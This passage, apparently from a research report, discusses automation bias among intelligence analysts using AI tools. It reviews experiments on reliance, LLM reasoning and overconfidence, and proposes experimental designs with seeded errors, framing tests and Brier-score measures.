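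The analyst's first use of AI introduced the mistake, and the second may have removed signs that would have made readers cautious, such as the uneven wording of a chatbot's answer. A label stating that AI had identified the cargo might have led officials to look sooner.

Automation bias depends on the organisation as well as the analyst. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, groups the causes under users, technical design and organisations. According to Schuler's summary of the CNN report, military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Without such a standard, an analyst has to decide alone how much checking is enough.

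One incident can't show how often such mistakes happen. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports circulated during the war, or how many were wrong. Commission errors are also more likely than omission errors to become public. If a chatbot had mistaken real weapons components for farm machinery, the military would probably have let the ship pass without sending planes, and there would have been no operation for anyone to describe to a reporter.

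### The aircraft experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security setting. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city residents.

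Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more aircraft with partly or fully hidden features, and had 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers they received advice and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied three features of the advice:

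- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing and training
- whether the advice was right or wrong

In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answers. When they received advice, they switched 23% of the time. The human analyst persuaded people to switch more often than the AI when the advisers were extensively tested, but less often when they were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a poorly trained human.

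The differences were small. The description "extensive testing" raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human. In one regression, the AI label itself is associated with 4.5 points more switching, but this may be an artifact of the comparison group, which appears to include the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch. Those rounds alone would create a gap of about 4.6 points even if people switched equally often for both advisers.

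Participants' skill also affected how often they switched. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. People with perfect scores also paid more attention to the AI's description, switching about 20% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 16% when it was not. By contrast, the tested human analyst persuaded people about 24% of the time whatever their practice score.

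These figures measure influence more than bias. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so it would have contradicted a participant's answer about half the time. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, a switching rate of 23% over all rounds means they switched in about 46% of disagreements. Participants had been right in only 53% of the practice rounds, which were easier. They had good reason to expect an extensively tested adviser to do better, and no way of knowing that its advice was no better than a coin toss, so they arguably switched too rarely.

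Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. Their main finding is that the predicted rate of switching after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overconfidence among those who know a little, and a better balance among those who know a lot. The evidence at the top is thin because few people scored highly, and only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

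Whether people switched in the right cases is a better sign of judgement. Among participants with low practice scores, Horowitz and Kahn measured the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one. It rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI may therefore help people choose which advice to follow, though people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways.

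The West Point cadets later did the same task and, like the public, received only a label and a one-word answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. To learn how analysts might respond to an LLM, researchers also have to study what it adds to a one-word answer, such as a written argument and a stated level of confidence.

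### Why fluent reasoning can increase reliance

A person's good writing is some evidence that they know the subject. A colleague who can explain in two clear pages why country A is about to attack has probably studied the subject. An LLM can write two equally clear pages about almost anything, whether or not its conclusion is right.

Bayes' rule shows the difference. If a reader has seen that a draft is fluent, then

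odds that it is right = odds before × P(fluent if right) / P(fluent if wrong)

Suppose that 70% of drafts are right, whether a human or an LLM wrote them. Among human drafts, 80% of the right ones are fluent, but only 40% of the wrong ones are. Fluency then doubles the odds that a human draft is right, raising the probability from 70% to 82%. If nearly all of an LLM's drafts are fluent, fluency barely changes the odds and the probability stays at about 70%. A reader who has learned to trust fluent human drafts will therefore trust the LLM's drafts too much.

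An explanation can still help by giving the reader claims to check, and it may reveal a bad assumption. But a reader who checks only whether the argument is coherent may miss that it starts from a false claim. For example, an analysis could wrongly claim that a ship is carrying nuclear components, then give a well-reasoned account of where it is going and why.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an LLM's reasoning helps people who have information that the LLM lacks. They recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers. Each participant saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates, first alone and again with a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to take both judgments seriously.

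For the first 20 candidates, participants and the LLM had only scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants that the LLM did not have this score. The researchers had designed the task so that the LLM would be more accurate than people without the personality score but less accurate than people with it.

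One group saw only the LLM's recommendation. A second group also read one line of reasoning that led to it, and a third read three lines of reasoning that all led to it.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the LLM, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the LLM, participant has the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
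| Rise in accuracy when participants had the extra score, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants sensibly agreed with the LLM less often once they knew more than it did. But among those who read its reasoning, agreement fell less and accuracy rose less than among those who did not. Brief and extensive reasoning had similar effects, so shorter explanations would not have solved the problem. Reading the reasoning had this effect even though all participants had recorded an answer before seeing the LLM's recommendation.

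The harm may be smaller than the last row suggests. Chen and colleagues report that the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when participants and the LLM had the same information. The groups given reasoning therefore started from a higher level, which would reduce their later rise even if they ended up as accurate as the group without it. The gap of 2 to 3 points thus partly reflects a benefit in the first half of the experiment rather than a loss in the second.

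The reasoning was also more consistent than LLM output sometimes is, because the researchers had edited it so that every argument led to the same recommendation. Three arguments for one conclusion can look like independent confirmation, even though they come from the same model and the same two scores. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to reasoning that contained doubts or contradictions.

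Analysts often know things that an LLM does not. An analyst who covers country A may have read a report too sensitive to enter into the system, or heard from a source's handler that the source has become unreliable. The hiring task shows how a well-argued draft could lead the analyst to give such knowledge too little weight. But participants had known the task for only a few minutes. An experienced analyst might hold to private knowledge more firmly, or be more impressed by reasoning in the profession's own language.

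A field experiment on innovation funding found a similar effect. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Lane and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen entries to an MIT innovation challenge. Some worked alone, some received an AI's recommendations, and some received recommendations with written reasons. Evaluators who received reasons were more likely to follow the AI, but did not make better choices than those who received recommendations alone. Chen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that justifications can hinder human oversight. Screening many entries quickly is fairly similar to an analyst's triage, but no later event shows whether a rejected idea was good, in the way an attack can show that a dismissed warning was correct.

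### Stated confidence

An LLM can also influence how sure readers are, even when it improves their answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, compared people with five LLMs on yes-or-no reasoning questions. They generated the questions by computer so that the LLMs were unlikely to have seen them in training. They measured overconfidence as

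overconfidence = average stated probability of being right − share of answers that are right

People were right 66% of the time and put their chance of being right at 70% on average, so they were overconfident by 4 percentage points. The LLMs were overconfident by between about 20 points, for OpenAI's o1, and 60 points, for GPT-3.5. The more accurate models stated about the same confidence as the less accurate ones.

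The LLMs were especially misleading when their stated confidence fell below 100%. When the three best models stated 100% confidence, they were right roughly 80 to 86% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, a drop of 10 points in stated confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. An answer with 90% confidence would therefore be right only about 55 to 61% of the time, not much better than a guess on a yes-or-no question.

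In a second experiment, participants answered questions, saw an answer from one of the three best models, and could then revise their answers and their confidence. Some also saw the model's stated confidence. A control group could revise without help.

| | LLM's answer | LLM's answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in overconfidence, all participants | 4.2 points | 7.6 points |
| Rise in accuracy, participants less sure at first | 8.6 points | 11.9 points |
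| Rise in overconfidence, participants less sure at first | 7.0 points | 14.1 points |

Across all participants, the LLM's help raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. This justified some increase in confidence, but participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Showing them the LLM's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy further, but it significantly increased overconfidence. Participants who started out more confident than average became neither more accurate nor more overconfident.

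The shift could be large enough to change the wording of an assessment. Suppose an analyst is well calibrated, starts at 56%, and responds like the less confident participants who saw both the answer and the confidence. The analyst's accuracy would rise by 12 points, which would justify a probability of 68%, or "likely". But the stated probability would rise by 26 points to 82%, or "very likely". A minister who would put troops on alert for a likely attack might order a full mobilisation for a very likely one.

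Sun and colleagues make a similar point with a mathematical model of investment. If people commit more resources when they feel surer, the harm from extra overconfidence can outweigh the benefit of improved accuracy. The LLM's help is still beneficial for decisions that depend only on which answer is right.

The benefit came partly from people and LLMs being unsure about different questions. Their confidence had a correlation of only 0.08, so an uncertain person usually received an answer of average quality rather than an especially bad one. Analysts and LLMs that work from the same few reports might be unsure about the same questions, which would make the LLM's help less useful. The models in the study are also far behind those of late 2026, which may judge their own accuracy better. But even with newer models, readers may still gain more confidence than the improvement in their own accuracy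 justifies.

### Time pressure and workload

AI systems appeal to military and intelligence organisations partly because they save time. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, a US military tool that combines data to help identify targets. Units of the 18th Airborne Corps used it with twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. There is no sign that Maven was involved in the ship incident, but a smaller and faster team has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

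AI drafts save analysts writing time, but managers may fill that time with more questions instead of leaving it for checking. Suppose that reading the sixty reports on country A takes four hours, and that an analyst without AI answers one question of this size in an eight-hour day. With AI drafts, the manager assigns four a day. The analyst now has two hours for each question, enough to read at most half of the reports even if they do nothing else. Requiring a human to approve every draft would not give the analyst more time. Kahn argues that such a rule creates a false sense of security, because a person in front of a machine may still accept whatever it produces.

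In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward speed and easily readable products, which gradually makes it harder for analysts to sustain deep understanding and to admit what they don't know. In Edmondson's view, these pressures rarely cause an immediate mistake, so they would be hard to detect. This is one practitioner's argument and not a measurement, but the example of the four questions shows how such damage could happen without anyone intending it.

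The experimental evidence on time pressure is less clear. In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice and about 4 points more often after human advice, so the effect was not specific to AI. These rounds had a shorter time limit, but they also had a more obscured aircraft and always came last, so poorer visibility or fatigue could also explain the increase. As in the student-grade and pathology experiments, greater reliance under time pressure isn't necessarily a mistake.

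### Rare errors

A more accurate AI can make people less likely to notice its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. LLM mistakes are also hard to notice because they are often plausible. Unlike a frozen screen, a well-written paragraph that names the wrong cargo shows no obvious sign of error.

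People stop checking AI output when serious errors are rare because each one takes so long to find. If each check takes 15 minutes and one AI summary in ten contains a serious error, an analyst who checks thoroughly finds one every two and a half hours on average. If one summary in 200 contains such an error, finding one takes an average of 50 hours. An analyst who has found nothing for weeks may reasonably conclude that the time is better spent on other work.

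If analysts check AI output less as the AI improves, much of the improvement can be lost. Suppose a system makes a serious error in 10% of its summaries and analysts catch 80% of those errors. Then 2% of the summaries they pass on are wrong. If a new system makes serious errors in only 2% of its summaries, but analysts now catch only 10% of them, 1.8% are still wrong. The analysts have saved a great deal of time, but the finished work is hardly more accurate, even though the new system makes one-fifth as many errors.

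Researchers disagree about how much training helps. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, whereas Kahn and colleagues regard it as mainly a problem of human factors and training. The cadets' results partly support the second view, but the study compared existing groups rather than randomly assigning participants to training.

Checking everything is not the right answer either. A check is worth making if

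p × d × L > c

where p is the probability of an error, d is the chance that the check will find it, L is the loss that the error would cause, and c is the cost of the check. For a routine summary of local news, p and L may both be so small that a check wastes time. The Chinese ship was at the other extreme. Even if the chatbot misidentified only one cargo in a thousand, and an hour with the manifest would have revealed the mistake only half the time, that hour would have been worth spending if a mistaken boarding cost more than 2,000 hours of an analyst's work.

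## Experiments that separate anchoring, framing and automation bias

The public accounts of the Chinese ship don't show whether the analyst skipped a check or made one and misread the manifest. Researchers can distinguish these errors by controlling what analysts see and recording what they open. They can isolate anchoring and framing by changing one feature of an AI summary at a time. Most parts of such an experiment have been tried on lay people and doctors, but no published study seems to have combined them in one experiment on intelligence analysts.

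### One dossier and seven groups

Suppose researchers compile twenty unclassified reports on a real military build-up from the past, rename the countries A and B, and ask analysts how likely A is to attack B within three months. The researchers know what happened and the analysts do not. A computer assigns each analyst at random to one of seven groups:

| Group | What the analysts receive |
|---|---|
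| No AI | The dossier only |
| AI after | The dossier, then an accurate AI summary once they have recorded a first judgement |
| AI before | The same summary, then the dossier |
| Threat emphasis | As in "AI before", but the summary stresses the signs of an attack |
| Exercise emphasis | As in "AI before", with the same facts as the threat version but stress on the signs of an exercise |
| Seeded error | As in "AI before", but one claim in the summary is false |
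| Human label | As in "AI before", but the researchers describe the text as a colleague's work |

All the summaries end with the same estimate, a 30% chance of attack. Every group has the same total time and can open any report in the dossier. The researchers fix the text of each summary in advance, because an LLM that wrote a new one for each analyst would add unplanned differences. Random assignment spreads careful and careless analysts across the groups, so a large gap between two groups probably comes from what they read.

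A seeded error is a mistake that experimenters place in AI output to see whether readers catch it. Here the summary could include the false claim that A has moved its bridging equipment to the border, which a satellite image in the dossier contradicts. The dossier has to contain evidence against the error because analysts would otherwise have no way to catch it.

### What each comparison measures

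| Comparison | Effect it estimates | What remains mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| AI before and no AI | Total effect of the summary | Useful information, anchoring and lighter reading of the dossier |
| AI before and AI after | Effect of seeing the summary first | Anchoring on the AI, and commitment to a recorded first judgement |
| Threat and exercise emphasis | Emphasis framing | Reasonable guesses about why the writer stressed those facts |
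| Seeded error and AI before | Effect of one false claim | Failure to check, and reasonable trust in a usually accurate tool |
| Human label and AI before | Effect of the stated source | Different beliefs about how accurate each source is |

The comparison between "AI before" and "AI after" is the closest of these to a test of anchoring, and there is some evidence that order matters. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a number either before or after background information and then made an estimate. Estimates were closer to the number when it came first. Their distance from it averaged 0.51 of the distance between the number and the truth, compared with 0.68 when the number came second. The size of the effect is uncertain because the reported standardised effect of 0.52 doesn't fit the means and standard deviations, which imply about 0.79.

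Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a similar pattern with AI text. They showed 278 people descriptions of four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first. The summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first and 0.4 points when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. The summary's smaller effect in second place may be partly reasonable, since people who have already read the reviews have less to learn from a summary.

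Researchers testing whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment have to compare the judgements both groups make once they have seen everything. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 lay people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI that was wrong about the third. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. That gap is not strong evidence for judging first, because the first group had not yet seen the AI's mistake. Once they had seen it and could revise their answers, only 43% were right. In the other group, 34% were right when they confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, and the difference between 43% and 34% could easily be due to chance.

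Early advice can also push people's estimates away from it. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies in which some people formed an opinion before receiving advice and others received the advice first. Those who received it first gave fewer estimates close to the advice, and were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to search for more cues. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, those who judged first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice, but both groups did better than people who received no advice. In the country A experiment, an early summary might therefore pull some analysts closer to 30% and push others away. These effects could cancel out in the average, so researchers should look at the full spread of estimates.

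Recording a first judgement may change the final one, since analysts may defend a number they have written down. To measure this, researchers could split the "AI after" group. Half would record an estimate before they saw the summary, and the other half would spend the same time on the dossier without recording anything. A difference between their final estimates would come from recording the first one. Researchers could split the no-AI group in the same way, asking half for two judgements and half for one.

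Even then, varying the order tests anchoring only indirectly, because a summary contains facts as well as a number. An eighth group could read the same summary with an estimate of 70% instead of 30%, so the researchers could calculate an anchoring index.

Labelling an AI-generated summary as human-written lets researchers separate the effect of the source from the effect of the content. Horowitz and Kahn kept the wording identical for their AI and human advisers, but the advice was only a one-word answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. If analysts also repeated a seeded error equally often under both labels, the problem would be too much reliance on advice in general, and a remedy aimed only at AI would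 miss part of it. To test this, researchers would have to put the human label on both the accurate summary and the one with the seeded error. They should also ask analysts afterwards who they thought had written the text, because some may recognise an LLM's style and disbelieve the label.

### Two summaries with the same facts

The threat and exercise summaries must contain the same facts, or the experiment will measure the effect of information along with the effect of emphasis. Researchers can start by listing every fact from the reports that they want to include, along with its caveats, and then write both versions from the list. The threat version might read:

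> Country A has a brigade with 80 tanks at a training area 30 km from the border with B, up from 50 at this time last year. A second brigade has orders to join it by rail by 10 June. A defence ministry source, who has been right about half the time, heard from a colleague that both brigades will stay after the annual exercise if talks with B fail. The exercise runs at the training area from 12 to 26 June. The bridging equipment that A's army would need to cross the border river is in a depot 400 km away.

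The exercise version puts the same facts in a different order:

> The bridging equipment that A's army would need to cross the border river is in a depot 400 km away. A's annual exercise runs from 12 to 26 June at a training area 30 km from the border with B. A brigade with 80 tanks is there, up from 50 at this time last year, and a second brigade has orders to join it by rail by 10 June. A defence ministry source, who has been right about half the time, heard from a colleague that both brigades will stay after the exercise if talks with B fail.

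Two people who don't know the purpose of the study can then each break both texts into single claims and mark any claim that appears in only one text. They should treat "30 km from the border" and "close to the border" as different claims, and a missing caveat as a missing fact. They should also check whether a reader could infer each sentence in one version from the other version. An LLM can do a first pass, but people should settle the disputed cases.

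Small words can imply facts that a list of claims misses. If only one version said that the bridging equipment is "still" in its depot, readers could infer that the writer expected it to move. Researchers can also give each version to a separate group of readers and ask factual questions, such as where the equipment is and how reliable the source has been, with the text in front of them. Similar answers from both groups would suggest that the versions convey the same facts. Researchers should then ask another small group which conclusion each version favours. If this group can't tell, the two versions are too similar to test framing.

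Wang and colleagues' summaries would fail these checks. The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing its judgements, so the camera's autofocus was fast in one and slow in the other. This kept the topics and structure constant, which suited their question about positive and negative summaries. But a buyer who prefers the camera with the fast autofocus is responding to a difference in the facts, not the framing.

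Analysts may also have a sensible reason to respond to emphasis, since writers usually put the most important point first. Researchers can remove that reason by telling some analysts in both groups that a computer ordered the facts at random. If those analysts' judgments still differ between the two versions, the difference fails the relevance test.

### Brier scores and calibration

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

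Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. One example is the analyst who moved from 40% to 61% after reading an AI assessment. If A does not attack, the score rises from 0.40² = 0.16 to 0.61² = 0.37, so the AI made the estimate worse. If A attacks, the score falls from 0.60² = 0.36 to 0.39² = 0.15. An analyst who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Analysts can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Suppose an analyst believes the probability is 40% and reports q. The expected score is 0.4(1 − q)² + 0.6q². Its derivative, 2q − 0.8, is zero at q = 0.4, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the analyst reports 40%.

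With a single dossier, a biased summary can score well. If A did not attack, any summary that lowers estimates of the chance of an attack will make them more accurate, even if it hides the best evidence for an attack. Researchers therefore need to repeat the experiment with several dossiers, some from cases that ended in an attack and some from cases that didn't, and average the scores.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events that analysts call 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. If only half of them happen, the analysts are overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. Good calibration isn't enough, because analysts can achieve it without distinguishing dangerous cases from the others. If 3 of 12 dossiers ended in an attack, an analyst who answered 25% every time would be perfectly calibrated.

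Measuring calibration also requires far more outcomes than the other measures do. If sixty analysts each judge the same 12 dossiers, they produce 720 estimates, but researchers can compare those estimates with only 12 outcomes. If one attack surprised everybody, all sixty estimates for that dossier will look badly calibrated. Researchers could add questions to each dossier, such as whether the second brigade arrived on time, though answers about the same crisis will still be related.

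### Commission errors and checking

Some analysts would make the same mistake without AI, so the number who repeat a seeded error overstates the harm. Suppose each group has 60 analysts. In the seeded-error group, 24 (40%) write that the bridging equipment has moved. In the no-AI group, 6 (10%) write the same because they misread the satellite image. The false summary then raises the error rate by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 45.

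The measured rate of automation bias also depends on which rounds researchers count. Kahn and colleagues report that West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. The cadets' figure is 20 mistakes in 516 rounds, but the AI was right in about half of those rounds. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. A cadet can only switch to a wrong answer after starting with a right one. If the cadets started with the right answer as often as they did during practice, they gave it up in about 10% of the rounds in which the AI contradicted it.

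The number of mistakes doesn't show how analysts made them, so the software should also record which reports they open, when, and for how long. If 18 of the 24 analysts who repeated the error never opened the satellite image, those 18 relied on the summary instead of checking it, which is automation bias. The other six opened the image and may have misread it, or trusted the summary more than what they saw. Comparing analysts who opened the image with those who didn't can mislead, because careful analysts are more likely to open it and also less likely to make other mistakes. Comparing whole groups is safer, for instance by measuring whether the summary reduced the share of analysts who opened the image.

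Whether a wrong answer shows that someone rejected good advice can depend on when they chose it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for medical emergencies. In 69 cases, participants gave a wrong answer although the display had shown the right recommendation. In 51 of these cases, they had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. They switched to a wrong answer afterwards in only 15.

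Logs are also more reliable than people's own accounts of what influenced them. Wang and colleagues found that participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, even when the summary had changed their opinions more.

Seeded errors reveal only commission errors. To measure omission errors, researchers can leave a diagnostic report out of the summary, count how many analysts mention it, and compare that count with the no-AI group's. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar test with ten breast-screening readers and 60 examinations. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that an omission can do as much harm as a false claim. Kahn and colleagues' design could not detect such errors because participants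 who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures this with two rates. Both require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and both exclude cases where the first answer matched the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

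Relative AI reliance is how often a person's final answer is right when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. If there are 40 such cases and the final answer is right in 30 of them, relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75.

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the final answer was right, counting only cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. If the final answer was right in 12 of 20 such cases, the rate is 12/20 = 0.60.

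The analysts answered 42 of these 60 disagreements correctly, compared with 20 if they had always kept their own answer and 40 if they had always followed the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports a switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which people change to the AI's answer. Here it is (30 + 8)/60, or 63%, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they switched in the right cases.

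Neither rate is informative without the other. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. Someone who tosses a coin scores about 0.5 on both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes appropriate reliance as an ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. One way to measure that ability is to compare how often people switch when the AI is right with how often they switch when it is wrong. In the example these figures are 75% and 40%, a gap of 35 percentage points. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases. The 95% confidence interval for the self-reliance score of 0.60 runs from about 0.39 to 0.81.

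This comparison changes the meaning of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. They had 199 people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. They took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But it means that people switched in 28% of cases when the AI was wrong, almost as often as the 30% when it was right, so they mostly kept their first answers either way. In the group that also saw which words had influenced the AI, people switched in 31% of cases when the AI was wrong and 39% when it was right, so explanations may have helped them tell right advice from wrong.

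The West Point study shows why researchers should exclude cases in which the AI agrees with a participant's initial answer. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials. But the 516 trials counted are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer, and keeping that answer does not indicate algorithm aversion.

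In the country A experiment, researchers could calculate the two rates only for the "AI after" group, because nobody else records a judgement before seeing the AI's. That group would also have to see some summaries with a wrong conclusion across the series of dossiers. The researchers would need to turn probabilities into yes-or-no answers, perhaps by counting anything above 50% as a prediction of attack. A move from 49% to 51% would then count as a switch, while a fall from 95% to 55% would not, so they should report the Brier score alongside the rates.

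Reliance on AI drafts is also hard to measure because an analyst can adopt one paragraph and reject the next. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the few studies of reliance on LLMs mostly used true-or-false judgements of factual statements. A study of draft assessments could calculate the rates for each important claim instead of for the whole text.

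### Known outcomes and hindsight

In intelligence work, the right answer may never become known. If a country does not attack, its leaders may still have planned an attack and cancelled it. Asking about an observable event, such as whether troops crossed the border by a certain date, avoids part of this problem. Agudo and colleagues instead had people rate in advance how strongly each witness statement suggested guilt or innocence, and counted an answer as right if it matched the direction of those ratings. Intelligence researchers could have a panel of experts rate reports in the same way, but an analyst who noticed something the panel had missed would be marked wrong.

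Historical cases have real outcomes, but hindsight can bias the choice of reports. A researcher who knows that an attack took place may choose the reports that now look like warnings and leave out the false alarms from the same week. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should therefore select the reports, using only those available on the day of the judgement. Analysts may also recognise the case despite the false names. Researchers can ask them at the end whether they did, and check whether excluding those who recognised it changes the results. A drawback of false names is that they prevent analysts from using what they know about the real country.

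The LLM's training data may also include accounts of the war and its outcome. If so, the model may pick out the reports that turned out to matter, even when the prompt contains only the dossier. Its summary would then look more useful than one written during an unfolding crisis. Researchers can ask the model to identify the real case from the disguised dossier, but a failure to name it doesn't rule out this problem. Events from after the model's training are safer, provided it can't search the web.

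### How often to seed an error

Experimenters usually make AI errors much more common than they are in practice, because otherwise they would have too few to study. One trial covered in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* put errors into three of six cases. In another experiment it covers, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%. According to the review, these figures can't be applied directly to clinics, where AI errors are much rarer and readings have consequences.

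Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that their AI was wrong half the time, although its accuracy on the full task was 86%. This choice affects any conclusion about whether people should have relied on the AI more. Participants without explanations were right 54% of the time with the AI's help, slightly better than the AI's 50% on the chosen reviews. If they had kept the same two rates with an AI that was right 86% of the time, and their first answers had been independent of the AI's, they would have been right about 65% of the time, compared with 86% if they had always followed the AI.

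An analyst who has caught two false claims will probably also check the next summary more closely than usual, so an experiment with frequent errors may understate the harm from a single one. A reasonable compromise is to give each analyst 12 dossiers and seed one error, never in the first. With 60 analysts, that gives 60 chances to observe the response to an error, compared with about 14 in the same 720 summaries if errors occurred naturally at a rate of 2%.

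The researchers can then scale the result to the real error rate of an agency's AI summaries. If a false claim raises the rate of mistaken assessments by 30 percentage points and 2% of summaries contain one, AI errors add mistakes to about 0.6% of assessments. This assumes that analysts check as carefully when errors are rare as they do in the experiment, but they may not.

Analysts who guess that the study is about AI mistakes will check the material more than usual. Researchers can describe the study truthfully but broadly, as one about how people use different kinds of material, and include tasks without AI. Afterwards they should ask each analyst what they thought the purpose was. They also have to tell everyone who read the false claims which ones they were, so that nobody uses them in real work.

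### Different analysts or the same analysts

In a between-person design, each analyst belongs to one group. Nobody can compare the two framings or learn from an earlier seeded error, but the design needs many people. Suppose estimates within a group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of analysts per group is

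n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/10)² ≈ 63

An experiment with seven groups needs 441 analysts. If each spends 90 minutes on one dossier, it takes about 660 hours of analysts' time. Many agencies could not spare so many people, and colleagues who talk about the study would complicate it further.

In a within-person design, each analyst works under several conditions, so differences in skill and caution largely cancel out. If an analyst's estimates under two conditions correlate at 0.5 once the researchers adjust for differences between the dossiers, the same calculation gives 32 analysts. Testing seven conditions would take about 340 hours of analysts' time in total, but each analyst would have to work for ten and a half hours, and the researchers would have to prepare seven dossiers. Each dossier should appear equally often under each condition so that an easy case doesn't favour one condition.

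An analyst can't usefully judge the same dossier twice. Rosbach and colleagues left at least two weeks between their pathologists' two readings of each image, but a dossier about two countries on the brink of war is probably easier to remember than an image of tissue. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases without an LLM and then again with one on the same day. Any improvement could have come partly from seeing the cases a second time, and a group that judged them twice without AI would have shown how much.

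Some conditions also change how analysts behave in later ones. An analyst who discovers a seeded error may distrust every later summary, and one who has just recorded a judgement before seeing the summary may keep forming one privately when the summary comes first. Agudo and colleagues put the AI's only mistake last in their first experiment. This kept the mistake from affecting the earlier cases, but it meant they could not separate its effect from that of fatigue or growing trust.

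With few analysts, a mixed design is probably best. Each analyst could judge some dossiers without AI and others with an accurate summary, in random order. Each would then read either the threat or the exercise version of a later dossier. Near the end, a random half of the analysts would read a summary containing the seeded error, and the other half would read an accurate summary of the same dossier. With 60 analysts, the comparison between the two halves could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise in mistaken claims from 10% to about 45%.

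## Shared errors in analytic teams and how to measure them

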